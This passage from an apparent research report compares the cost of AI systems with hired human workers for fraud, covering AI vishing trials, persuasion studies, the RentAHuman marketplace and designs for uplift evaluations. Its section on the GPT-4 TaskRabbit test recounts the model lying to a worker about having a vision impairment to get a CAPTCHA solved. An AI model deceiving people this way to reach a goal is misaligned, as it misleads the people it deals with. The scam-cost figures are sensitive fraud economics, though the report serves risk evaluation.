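The published costs cover only successful calls. The fourth column adds the cost of failed calls, assuming that a failed call costs as much as a successful one. The last column gives the hourly pay at which a human caller would cost the same for the time on the phone.

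| Scam | Successes | Cost of a successful call | Cost per success, with failures | Equivalent hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 2 of 5 | $0.12 | $0.30 | $3.54 |
| Gmail password | 3 of 5 | $0.28 | $0.47 | $9.00 |
| Instagram password | 2 of 5 | $0.19 | $0.48 | $8.88 |
| Bank transfer | 1 of 5 | $2.51 | $12.55 | $49.38 |
| Tax official demanding a gift card | 1 of 5 | $0.17 | $0.85 | $7.12 |

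The bank transfer cost so much because the model had to read the code of long web pages. A human caller would rarely fail with a victim this cooperative, so the AI's cost per success is the fairer figure to compare with a human caller's cost. Five attempts per scam are too few to make those figures precise.

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested persuasion in vishing, which is phishing by voice. They hired 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them some company secrets. Each person took three calls from an AI system called ViKing, and in one of them it tried to get a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number.

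Overall, 52% gave up the secret. The rate was 77% among people who had received no warning and 33% among those who knew that callers had tricked the company before. The secrets were fictional, so people may have guarded them less carefully than their own. Long pauses also revealed that the callers were AI. When told this afterward, 82% of participants said they had noticed at once or after a few exchanges.

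A scam call lasted 109 seconds on average and cost 38.5 cents, or between 50 cents and $1.16 per secret obtained, depending on the warning. Speech synthesis accounted for 28 cents of the cost of a call and the phone line for 3 cents.

### What a human caller costs

Figueiredo and colleagues didn't test human callers because making hundreds of calls would have taken too much staff time. Call-center wages can at least give an estimate of what human callers would cost. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* (Rogelberg, Fortune, August 2026) gives a range of about $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines and an average of $2,866 in the US. The table converts these to hourly wages, assuming 173 working hours a month. It leaves out the cost of the phone line, which every caller needs.

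| Caller | Hourly wage | Cost of a 109-second call | Cost if half the shift is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, lowest pay | $1.40 | 4 cents | 9 cents |
| Philippines, highest pay | $11.24 | 34 cents | 68 cents |
| US average | $16.54 | 50 cents | $1.00 |
| ViKing, 2024 | – | 35 cents | 35 cents |

ViKing cost less than an American caller but about eight times as much as the lowest-paid Filipino worker, or four times as much if that worker sat idle for half the shift. Even with that idle time, the worker would cost less per secret if at least 16% of targets gave one up, compared with 52% for ViKing. The worker would cost more per call than ViKing only if conversations filled less than an eighth of the shift. That could happen when few people answer, although an automatic dialer reduces the waiting. The wages also exclude the cost of managers and desks, and any extra pay a criminal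 employer would offer for the risk.

Two years of falling prices could eliminate the lowest-paid worker's cost advantage. At the GPT-5 prices quoted earlier, the language model's share of a call would fall from 6.5 cents to half a cent. Assuming speech synthesis also became 90% cheaper, the whole call would cost just over 4 cents, about the same as that worker's time. At equal cost, AI would still have the advantage in throughput, because a gang could run a thousand copies for one evening without paying anyone for the rest of the month.

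More recently, *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a phone farm, a set of centrally controlled phones, that the security company Human Security bought and took apart. The company estimates that a scam operation combining phones and AI could run on $2,790 a month. It argues that bots holding hundreds of conversations at once will replace compounds full of coerced workers with "a subscription and a prompt".

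The same $2,790 would pay five or six scam-compound workers at $500 a month. If each handles 36 chats, as the previous section assumed, they hold about 200 conversations in total. The farm saves money if it can handle many more conversations than this, or if the workers would need similar phones anyway. Both are plausible, but an estimate of the farm's running cost isn't enough to show that the farm would make the compounds uneconomic.

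### A check from lawful call centers

Lawful companies also pay people to talk to customers by phone, and they report how many they employ. If AI could match the quality of low-paid callers for much less money, call centers should be losing jobs even where wages are lowest.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide call-center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

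Contact centers and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7% increase to 1.68 million, according to industry figures cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan. Punongbayan warns that the industry could still have replaced some workers with AI, and that it might have grown faster without AI.

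These figures don't necessarily conflict. AI should replace expensive callers first, and some of the remaining work may move to cheaper countries. The table of call costs suggests the same order, since even the 2024 system cost less than American callers. However, Revelio Labs also finds that call-center employment has stalled or fallen in middle-income countries while other office work there has grown. The Philippine total also includes back-office work, so the two sources don't cover quite the same jobs.

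AI can also increase employment. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance helped customer support staff resolve 15% more problems per hour. Torsten Slok, an economist whom Rogelberg quotes, argues that companies buy more service when it gets cheaper. If AI lowers the cost of each conversation, scam gangs might likewise pursue more people instead of cutting staff.

Companies that have tried to replace staff describe mixed results. Miki Furman, the technology chief of an outsourcing firm, says that on some tasks AI now costs more than the labor it was meant to save (Ammachchi, 2026, *As AI Costs Rise, Value of “Labor Savings” Erodes*). His firm sells human labor, so his view isn't neutral. In the same article, an automation executive adds that companies often forget the engineers who keep such systems working. Revelio Labs reports that the head of the outsourcing company TaskUs expects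 AI agents to cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%, which would still be far less than the 27-fold saving in the phishing table.

Call centers are an imperfect guide to fraud. A bank's chatbot has to give correct answers and protect customers' data, while a scammer can tolerate many mistakes as long as some victims pay. Scammers also have to avoid having their accounts closed, which lawful companies don't. Still, the employment figures make it unlikely that AI had become far cheaper than low-paid workers for every kind of conversation by 2025.

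### Out-raising professional fundraisers

The strongest evidence that AI can beat skilled people at getting money comes from a charity appeal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text chat. Some participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

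People who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, so Claude's effect was more than three times as large. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence gap between Claude and the canvassers is well established (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1).

This result is about quality because the researchers measured how much money each conversation raised, not what it cost. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour to get their best effort. A typical ten-minute chat raised less than 7 pence but cost £23 in wages. We can't infer the normal cost of fundraising from these wages, and almost any AI would be cheap by comparison.

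The AI's quality advantage would outweigh the savings from cheaper labor even if the human worked for nothing. A free worker as good as these canvassers would bring in 6.6 pence per chat, so the AI would still earn more as long as its side of the chat cost less than 14.7 pence. If it wrote five replies of 400 tokens and read 2,000 tokens before each, its side would cost about 10 cents, or 7 pence, at the hypothetical premium price from the previous section.

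It is less clear whether a scammer would gain as much. The donors were giving away a small bonus they had just received, while the canvassing firm's real donors had given an average of about £36 each. Most scams ask for much more than that. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave. The lack of a lasting effect would matter much less to a scammer who has already taken the money than to a charity that wants repeat donations.

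### Cheap persuaders in the same experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran three experiments on political opinions that included cheaper workers. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with someone who argued for it, and then rated it again. The persuaders were ordinary online workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters or professional canvassers. The last column shows their basic pay for 14 minutes divided by the number of points they moved opinion.

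| Persuaders | Basic hourly pay | Shift in opinion | AI's lead | Pay per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | £12 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | £0.60 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | £0.78 |
| Champion debaters | £30 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | £0.84 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | £4.73 |

Replacing the canvassers with ordinary workers raises the AI's lead from 5.9 points to 8.2 and cuts the human cost per point by almost 90%. A test against experts therefore gives a reasonable, slightly low estimate of the AI's lead but greatly overstates how much money the AI saves. Even £12 an hour is more than ten times what the compound worker in the phishing table earns, and nobody has tested how persuasive such a worker would be under the same conditions.

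The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, persuasion correlated closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

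If that explanation is right, the study understates how well humans would do in a real scam. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using chatbot text, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the human persuaders. Scam-compound workers paste from scripts all day. A worker with a good stock of prepared paragraphs could send claims, true or false, almost as fast as the AI, and might close much of the gap at no extra cost.

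## AI agents that hire people

Software has been buying cheap human labor since at least 2009, when the developer of Xrumer, the forum-spamming program described earlier, connected it to human CAPTCHA-solving services. Xrumer could buy only CAPTCHA solutions, but an AI agent can write a job advert for almost any task, choose among the applicants and answer their questions. An agent that hires people adds to the demand for cheap workers instead of replacing them, so the baseline for measuring its uplift is the same workers hired by a person.

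### RentAHuman's listings

RentAHuman.ai opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people, and within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 listings that were publicly visible on the afternoon of February 20. One listing can have places for many workers, so someone who wants 500 Instagram followers posts a single listing with 500 places and a price per worker. The 303 listings had 12,049 places in total.

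People post listings through the website. Software can post them with an API key, which lets any program use the site, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The site gives each kind of account a different identifier, so Mehta and Deshkumar could count 204 listings from the website, 52 from API keys and 47 from MCP. The last two, which they call programmatic channels, account for 32.7% of the listings.

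Both researchers read every listing separately, agreed closely on which ones raised security concerns, and sorted these into six types.

| Type | Listings | Median price per worker | Most places in one listing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | 100 | Open Gmail and Google Voice accounts |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 | Attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's profile |
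| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | 10 | Phone a library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | 500 | Follow a page |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | 1 | Assist with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | 50 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link and pass its identity check |

The typical abusive task probably paid around $10, since 30 of the 35 abusive listings belong to types with medians of $13 or less. According to the abstract, all six types are for sale at a median of $25 per worker, but that is the median for all listings on the site, abusive or not, except two jokes priced at about a million dollars.

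The paper also defines abuse broadly. Its largest type, reconnaissance, includes the library calls, a request for a GPS-tagged photograph of a glacier, and a request to hand a man a cold soft drink at a Barcelona venue at exactly 19:30. It also includes a much more worrying job to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them.

### Who was hiring, and who got paid

A programmatic listing doesn't have to come from an AI agent. A person can write a short script that posts with an API key, or approve each step a model takes through MCP. A bot can also control an ordinary browser and look like a web user. The true share of automated listings could therefore be higher or lower than 32.7%.

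The timing of the listings is good evidence that software posted some of them. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Of the programmatic listings, 42% appeared within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17% of the web listings. This doesn't show that a model decided what to buy. The 99 programmatic listings also came from only 28 accounts. The Gmail job and the impersonation job, two of the plainest cases of fraud, were both posted through the website.

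Mehta and Deshkumar describe the library calls as part of a closed loop, in which a program posts tasks and collects the answers without human review. But the poster told workers to submit their results to web addresses, some of which began with 127.0.0.1. That address always refers to the computer using it, so a worker who opened the link would not have reached the poster. This looks more like somebody testing a half-finished program than a closed loop.

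The prices are offers, and the study has no record of payments. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application or paid. If many posters behave this way, many of the follows they get through RentAHuman cost them nothing.

The study's figures for filled tasks contradict one another. In one passage, 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled, but elsewhere 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 is probably a count of places, because 194 of them belong to just nine listings. But 295 would be 2.4% of all places, which doesn't match the paper's overall fill rate of 0.8%. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters took the work without paying, but a poster who gave up or hired someone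 elsewhere would leave the same record.

Other totals also vary. The number of abusive listings is 35 in the table of types and 51 in a later test of screening rules. The application total appears as both 50,953 and 29,953. Even the lower figure is about 100 applications for each of the 295 places, so there was no shortage of people looking for work.

### Easier to order, but no cheaper

Posters on RentAHuman offered $12–15 for a Gmail account with Google Voice and $1 for a follow, even though having so many applicants should have kept prices low. In 2011, freelancers charged 30 cents for a phone-verified Gmail account and 2 cents for a Twitter follower. The RentAHuman prices are 40 to 50 times as high, and inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

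There is no sign that the site made fraud labor cheaper, though the products aren't identical. The 2011 prices were for orders of a thousand, the new Gmail job was open only to people in the US, and a follow from a real person is worth more than one from a bot. But small task sites paid only 13 cents for a social connection in 2020. Some posters may not have known the going rate, and those who never intended to pay could offer any amount.

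Mehta and Deshkumar argue that RentAHuman is also new because a program can order almost any task there, including physical ones, and the buyer doesn't have to search criminal forums. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because Freelancer.com was also an ordinary public website. In the 2011 study, 29.2% of sampled jobs there were abusive, compared with 12% to 17% on RentAHuman, depending on which count is right. An agent may not need a special marketplace. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that it could hire through Fiverr or Upwork once its user gives it card details or a login.

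An AI agent that hires workers mainly saves the time of the person who would otherwise hire them. Suppose that person earns $15 an hour and spends one minute per worker choosing applicants and checking screenshots. This adds 25 cents per worker, which raises the cost of a $1 follow by 25% but the cost of a $13 account by only about 2%. Automated hiring therefore saves the largest share of the cost on very small tasks, where bots already compete with people.

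Agents might also make it easier to hide a crime from the workers who carry it out. Krook describes a scheme in which each worker does one innocent-looking piece of a crime and only the agent knows the plan. Workers who don't know they are taking a risk won't ask for extra pay, and they have little to tell the police. A human organizer can divide up a job the same way, but has to manage all the workers personally.

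### RentAHuman after its launch

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) provides the most careful later count. Searches of RentAHuman and a rival, Human Pages, on May 31 returned 981 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman. About a fifth were not jobs. Some were promotions, and others were people offering their own services, which Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* had reported within a week of RentAHuman's launch. Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings probably include some listings that aren't jobs too.

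Posters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 real tasks. Of all 779, 72 (9%) carried a label that linked the poster to an agent or bot, 71 on RentAHuman and one on Human Pages. In February, nearly all the programmatic listings carried the label "human", so the 9% figure doesn't show that agent activity had declined since then.

Three quarters of the agent-labeled tasks involved doing something in the physical world, compared with 45% of the human-labeled ones, as one would expect if agents hire people for things they can't do themselves. But the 72 listings came from only 20 names, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork, so YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis. YeckehZaare also couldn't observe whether anyone did the work or got paid.

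A review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), calls for measurements on other platforms before anyone generalizes about how common abuse is. There is currently little to measure. A third marketplace, GoHireHumans, had no listings in May and four in August, and Human Pages had no open listings in August.

RentAHuman's volume of business is also in doubt. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, summarizes an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. A researcher had downloaded the site's unprotected data in February and found zero bookings on every profile. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. The zeros may cover only direct bookings, which the site's software handles separately from listings, so they don't necessarily contradict the filled places in Mehta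 and Deshkumar's data.

According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, a *WIRED* reporter offered himself for hire at $5 an hour for two days, but no agent approached him. When he applied for jobs, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material for an AI startup, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

RentAHuman is still running, but its growth has slowed sharply since the first two weeks. It claimed 776,000 sign-ups by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, gives just over 787,000 profiles but no number of completed tasks. The company's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, *RentAHuman*, describes a team of three whose projects include an AI-managed laundromat and collecting data for robotics companies. Agents can post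 jobs on the site, but nobody has yet shown that they hire people for fraud on any scale.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In the best-known case of an AI system hiring someone, the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR) had GPT-4 hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, in a test before the model's release in March 2023. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. News coverage such as VICE's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* presented this as a model deceiving a person to achieve a goal.

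*The TaskRabbit example*, ARC Evals' original account of GPT-4's attempt to hire a person, describes researchers doing much of the work. They prompted GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account at 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service, because the model couldn't read images. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked on its behalf and was forgiving when its commands were unclear.

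GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the 2Captcha account within about 15 minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it faced another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate it to a copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. The researcher replaced that idea with a new one, that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer. It sent a second screenshot, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 came up with the lie it told in reply without the researcher's help. By the time it had thanked, reviewed and tipped the worker, the second CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

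The bill was $28.64 before the tip, and the login never worked. A solving service would have charged less than a cent for the same puzzles, and anyone who could see the screen could have opened the account alone in a few minutes. The agent was therefore worse than no assistance, so its uplift was negative. The episode is still useful as an early example of an agent paying to get around something it couldn't do, although it needed a hint.

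### Counting the wages

If evaluators don't let an agent pay anyone, they may record a failure that a real attacker could fix for a fraction of a cent. ARC Evals (2024) recommends that evaluators treat failures differently when a little more work on the model would probably fix them. The same reasoning applies to failures that a little money would fix. But evaluators who let the agent hire people have to include the workers' pay in the cost of each result.

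The invented account-making agent from the first section shows why. It costs 6 cents per attempt, plus 3 cents for checking, and 20 of its 100 attempts succeed. Suppose another 50 get stuck at a step a person could complete, and 40 of these succeed once the agent pays for help.

| | No hired help | Help at 4 cents | Help at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and checking, 100 attempts | $9 | $9 | $9 |
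| Wages for 50 stuck attempts | – | $2 | $50 |
| Usable accounts | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Cost per usable account | 45 cents | 18 cents | 98 cents |

In that example, workers who did the whole job cost 44 cents per usable account. A test that banned hiring would show no savings from using the agent. If the agent can hire help at 4 cents, it costs less than half as much as the workers, but if help costs $1, it costs more than twice as much. An evaluator who allowed hiring but forgot to count the wages would report 15 cents in both cases.

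Evaluators should also record what the agent actually pays, because agents may overpay. GPT-4 offered $20 without looking for a cheaper seller, and posters on RentAHuman offered many times the old freelance rates. Waiting for workers can also slow an agent down. GPT-4's last CAPTCHA expired while it was dealing with its worker, and if an agent had to hire on a site where almost all openings go unfilled, its throughput would depend on how quickly it found people.

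## Should evaluations use a hired-labor baseline, and how?

For most of the tasks in the earlier sections, the attacker's alternative to AI was human labor. An evaluator who compares a model with an unaided novice therefore counts some help the attacker could already buy as uplift. In the phishing calculation, for instance, AI was 27 times cheaper than someone on a US wage writing separate emails, but twice as expensive as a scam-compound worker writing one email for a whole group.

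Lukošiūtė and Swanda want risk assessments to compare AI with the tools that attackers may already use. As a caution, they cite research on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make AI systems misread them. Researchers have written thousands of papers on these since 2013, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda know of no documented case in which an attacker did harm by using the mathematically optimized kind against a working product. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. Cheap workers may likewise be a simpler option than AI for fraud gangs. A developer who overestimates how much a model helps with scam messages could block harmless writing requests while the gangs carry on with their staff and scripts.

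Giving the control group human help has some precedent. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Some studies allowed the control group only basic internet search, while others gave it access to human experts or other software. The interviewees recommended that researchers describe the technology or workflow that the AI displaces, and a fraud gang's workflow usually includes paid workers.

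### Attackers who work alone

Many would-be attackers can't hire anyone. They may have no money or no contacts, or they may not want to tell a stranger what they are planning. A teenager who would never visit a criminal forum might still ask a chatbot. The realistic alternative for such a person is a search engine. That comparison fits Vaccaro, Song and colleagues' (2026) definition of harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm "beyond what conventional tools already enable".

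Some skills are also not for sale. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample threat description in which a small group of novices with about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen. At the $1.05 an hour that sites for small tasks paid in 2020, that budget would buy about 14,000 hours of routine fraud work, but the group could not hire a willing virologist because no open market offers one to criminals.

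Evaluators of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks therefore have good reason to use novices with web search as their baseline, and they put great effort into doing so. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited more than 7,000 people to help compare an unreleased model against internet access. Over 2,000 registered, and after checking their education and experience, the researchers had 527 usable test teams. A group with hired fraud workers would have added nothing to that study.

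Rodriguez and colleagues argue that complex cyberattacks have mostly been limited to well-funded groups because of the time and expertise they require, and that AI could remove that barrier. This would let beginners carry out attacks they couldn't before, whereas a gang that already employs experts would save some money.

A solo test can also serve as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss the objection to their own approach that evaluators should track abilities broadly, including those that attackers have no use for yet, because nobody can reliably predict which will become dangerous. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. Both points seem right. A cheap solo test is a sensible first screen, but it can't show how many working fraudsters would switch to the model.

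### Using more than one baseline

A model's total harm depends on how much it helps both established gangs and beginners. Suppose 100 gangs each steal $1 million a year, and 10,000 other people would like to commit fraud but don't know how. A model that raises each gang's takings by 5% adds $5 million in losses. If it also enables one in ten of the beginners to steal $2,000 each, that adds another $2 million. A study of only one group would miss the losses added by the other.

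The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed said the right control group depends on the question and the decision the study will inform. One of them warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on others. In fraud, the attacker's budget and the size of the job are part of the route. Mai and colleagues varied the attacker in their prompts, but evaluating uplift for an organized group also requires a different comparison.

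Using several baselines makes a study more expensive and lets people choose which results to quote. A developer could cite the comparison with hired workers, in which the model looks harmless, while a critic cites the comparison with novices. Researchers can limit this by naming the main comparison before they see any data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly asks developers to report whether they set their thresholds before or after the test. For fraud, hired labor is the most reasonable main comparison wherever people openly sell the task as a service, with web search as a second comparison for attackers who can't buy that service.

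### When workers run short

Using a single wage as the baseline implies that the attacker can hire any number of people at that price. That was not true on Zhubajie, the Chinese crowdturfing site, where a campaign with 300 tasks got only 204 submissions in four days. At the CAPTCHA service DeCaptcher, a customer who bid more got more answers per second within minutes. The service could hardly have recruited new workers in that time, so the extra answers probably came from workers who would otherwise have served other customers, and no customer would have gained if all of them had raised their bids.

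Fraud labor that is scarce this week can be plentiful in a few years. Between 2007 and 2010, employers of CAPTCHA solvers recruited in poorer countries, and pay fell by more than 90%. Evaluators can still use hired labor as a baseline, but they need a price for each volume and deadline instead of a single price.

### Managers, thieves and informers

Wages also leave out the cost of controlling workers. If a supervisor on $1,500 a month oversees 20 people who earn $500 each, supervision adds $75 per worker, or 15%. Rare events can add more. If each worker had a one-in-1,000 chance per month of tipping off the police, and the resulting raid cost the gang $500,000, the expected loss would be $500 per worker per month, as much as the wage.

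Those figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the people who run romance-baiting scams, which suggests the risk of arrest currently adds little to most gangs' costs. These gangs also have senior staff take over before any money moves, mainly because the final stage takes skill, but this probably reduces theft by junior workers too.

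AI agents have comparable problems. Someone has to supervise and repair them, and if a provider closes the gang's account, every copy stops at once, whereas workers usually quit one at a time. An evaluator should record these problems for both workers and agents, because leaving them out would favor whichever has more of them.

### Workers who already use AI

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said that workers used ChatGPT every day. A study that hired similar workers would therefore measure what a new agent adds to older models, which is what an attacker needs to know when deciding whether to buy the agent. But if five successive models each cut the cost of a scam by 15% relative to the previous one, the total reduction would be 56%, while each study would find only 15%.

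Evaluators already face this problem when they compare models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the practice with a European transport rule that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. The rule works in a mature industry with a stable standard, but AI companies use different comparisons and keep changing them.

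Some of the accumulated risk would be hard to undo. As *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes, a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have downloaded.

The simplest remedy is to report two comparisons. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many existing thresholds refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the humans in the comparison have AI. For fraud, the evaluator could compare the agent with today's workers using their usual chatbots, and with a fixed record of what workers could do without AI.

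That fixed record would be hard to create now. A LessWrong post about software engineers, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, observes that people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI, and suggests looking for older tasks with recorded human completion times. Fraud research has some similar records, including the CAPTCHA speeds from 2010, the freelance prices from 2011 and the task-site wages from 2020. They are safe to use only where the job has stayed much the same. This is true of typing out distorted text, but not of creating an account that survives for a month, because platforms have changed their defenses.

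### Labor that is cheap because of coercion

A captive worker costs the gang little because much of the burden falls on the worker. If an evaluation uses that low figure as its baseline, the model seems to provide less uplift the worse a gang treats its workers. In the earlier estimate for romance scams, an unpaid captive cost $3.05 per chat per month and GPT-5 cost $2.55, a saving of 16%. If a worker who was not captive handled the same 60 chats for $500 a month, each chat would cost $8.33, and GPT-5 would save 69%.

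Evaluators should still use the 16% to predict whether that gang will switch, because the gang's expenses don't include the suffering it causes, but they shouldn't use it to judge harm to society. A gang that replaced its captives with agents and stole the same amount might traffic fewer people, which would be a benefit. It might also sell the captives to another compound, or use the agents to reach more victims. So evaluators should report the gang's costs, the losses of scam victims and the effects on workers separately. Subtracting a hoped-for reduction in trafficking from the victims' losses would credit the model with a benefit that may never happen.

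### A proposed design

The evaluator starts by choosing one task, one kind of attacker and a definition of a usable result. The definition should be specific, such as "a review that is still online after 30 days" rather than "fake reviews". The attacker's description should include a budget, a deadline and any contacts in the trade, since these determine whom the attacker could hire.

The study then compares a novice alone, a novice with web search, hired workers with and without AI, and the agent. If the real attacker could let the agent pay people for help, the test should allow that too, and count their wages. For the workers and the agent, the evaluator records the same five things:

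| | Hired workers | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per usable result | Pay, recruitment, checking and failed work | Set-up, model fees, checking, failed attempts and any hired help |
| Throughput | Results per day, including busy periods | Results per day within the provider's limits |
| Maximum volume | Where higher pay stops attracting more people | Where accounts, phone numbers or computing run out |
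| Detection | Share removed after a day, a week and a month | The same, using the same kinds of accounts and internet addresses |
| Supervision | Managers' hours, theft and resignations | Engineers' and reviewers' hours, outages and closed accounts |

The cost-based methods described earlier cover parts of this table, but none of them prices the same volume of work from low-paid people.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives detailed advice on the human side of the test, much of it drawn from guidance on human baselines that Wei and colleagues published in 2025. Evaluators should report how many people took part, how they recruited and motivated them, what qualifications, time and tools the participants had, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Motivation matters because participants who don't try hard set a low standard, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

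The advice on motivation is harder to apply to fraud, because the same guidance recommends imitating a real attacker's conditions where possible, and real fraud workers on piece rates often cut corners. One seller of email accounts filled an order for 5,000 by repeating 508 of them. A study that pays generous bonuses for quality would measure people's best work. Paying 10 cents a task would measure the work an attacker actually gets, which is the better baseline for most fraud, provided that the researchers report the carelessness as part of the result.

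The study also has to be large enough. Suppose workers succeed half the time and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. Researchers would need about 385 independent results from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 650 per group. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants in total. A difference of ten percentage points matters, because in the phishing example it was worth more per email than the entire cost of the AI.

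Ten results from one worker would be less informative than one result from each of ten workers, because a careful worker tends to be careful every time. Researchers also have to stop the group without AI from using it. Paskov and colleagues list several ways, such as lending participants restricted laptops and letting them admit afterwards, without penalty, that they cheated. Blocking copy and paste might also work, but it would slow down people whose real job is largely pasting from scripts.

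Evaluators should plot cost against volume for at least two deadlines, with an uncertainty range. An average would hide the point at which an attacker has a reason to switch from hired labor to AI.

### An invented example

Suppose a shop wants fake reviews, and a review counts as usable if it is still online after a month. A novice working alone takes 30 minutes per review, and half survive, so the novice produces 40 usable reviews in a 40-hour week. With advice from a web search, the novice takes 20 minutes per review and 60% survive, which makes 72 a week. If the novice's time is worth $10 an hour, a usable review costs $10 without the search and $5.56 with it.

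Hired workers charge 50 cents per usable review for up to 1,000 a week. To attract more workers, the shop has to raise everyone's rate to 75 cents for 2,000 reviews a week, $1 for 3,000 and $1.50 for 4,000, after which there is nobody left to hire. An AI agent costs $2,000 to set up and 30 cents per usable review, and it can produce 10,000 a week. All these prices include checking and failures.

| Usable reviews | Novice alone | Novice with web search | Hired workers, one week | Agent, one week |
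|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 weeks | 1.4 weeks | $0.50 each | $20.30 each |
| 1,000 | 25 weeks | 14 weeks | $0.50 each | $2.30 each |
| 2,000 | 50 weeks | 28 weeks | $0.75 each | $1.30 each |
| 3,000 | 75 weeks | 42 weeks | $1.00 each | $0.97 each |
| 4,000 | 100 weeks | 56 weeks | $1.50 each | $0.80 each |
| 10,000 | 250 weeks | 139 weeks | Not available | $0.50 each |

For 1,000 reviews, the agent costs 77% less than the novice alone and 59% less than the novice with web search, and it finishes months earlier. But it costs 4.6 times as much as hired workers, who finish in the same week. Three evaluators using different baselines could each correctly report one of these results for the same agent.

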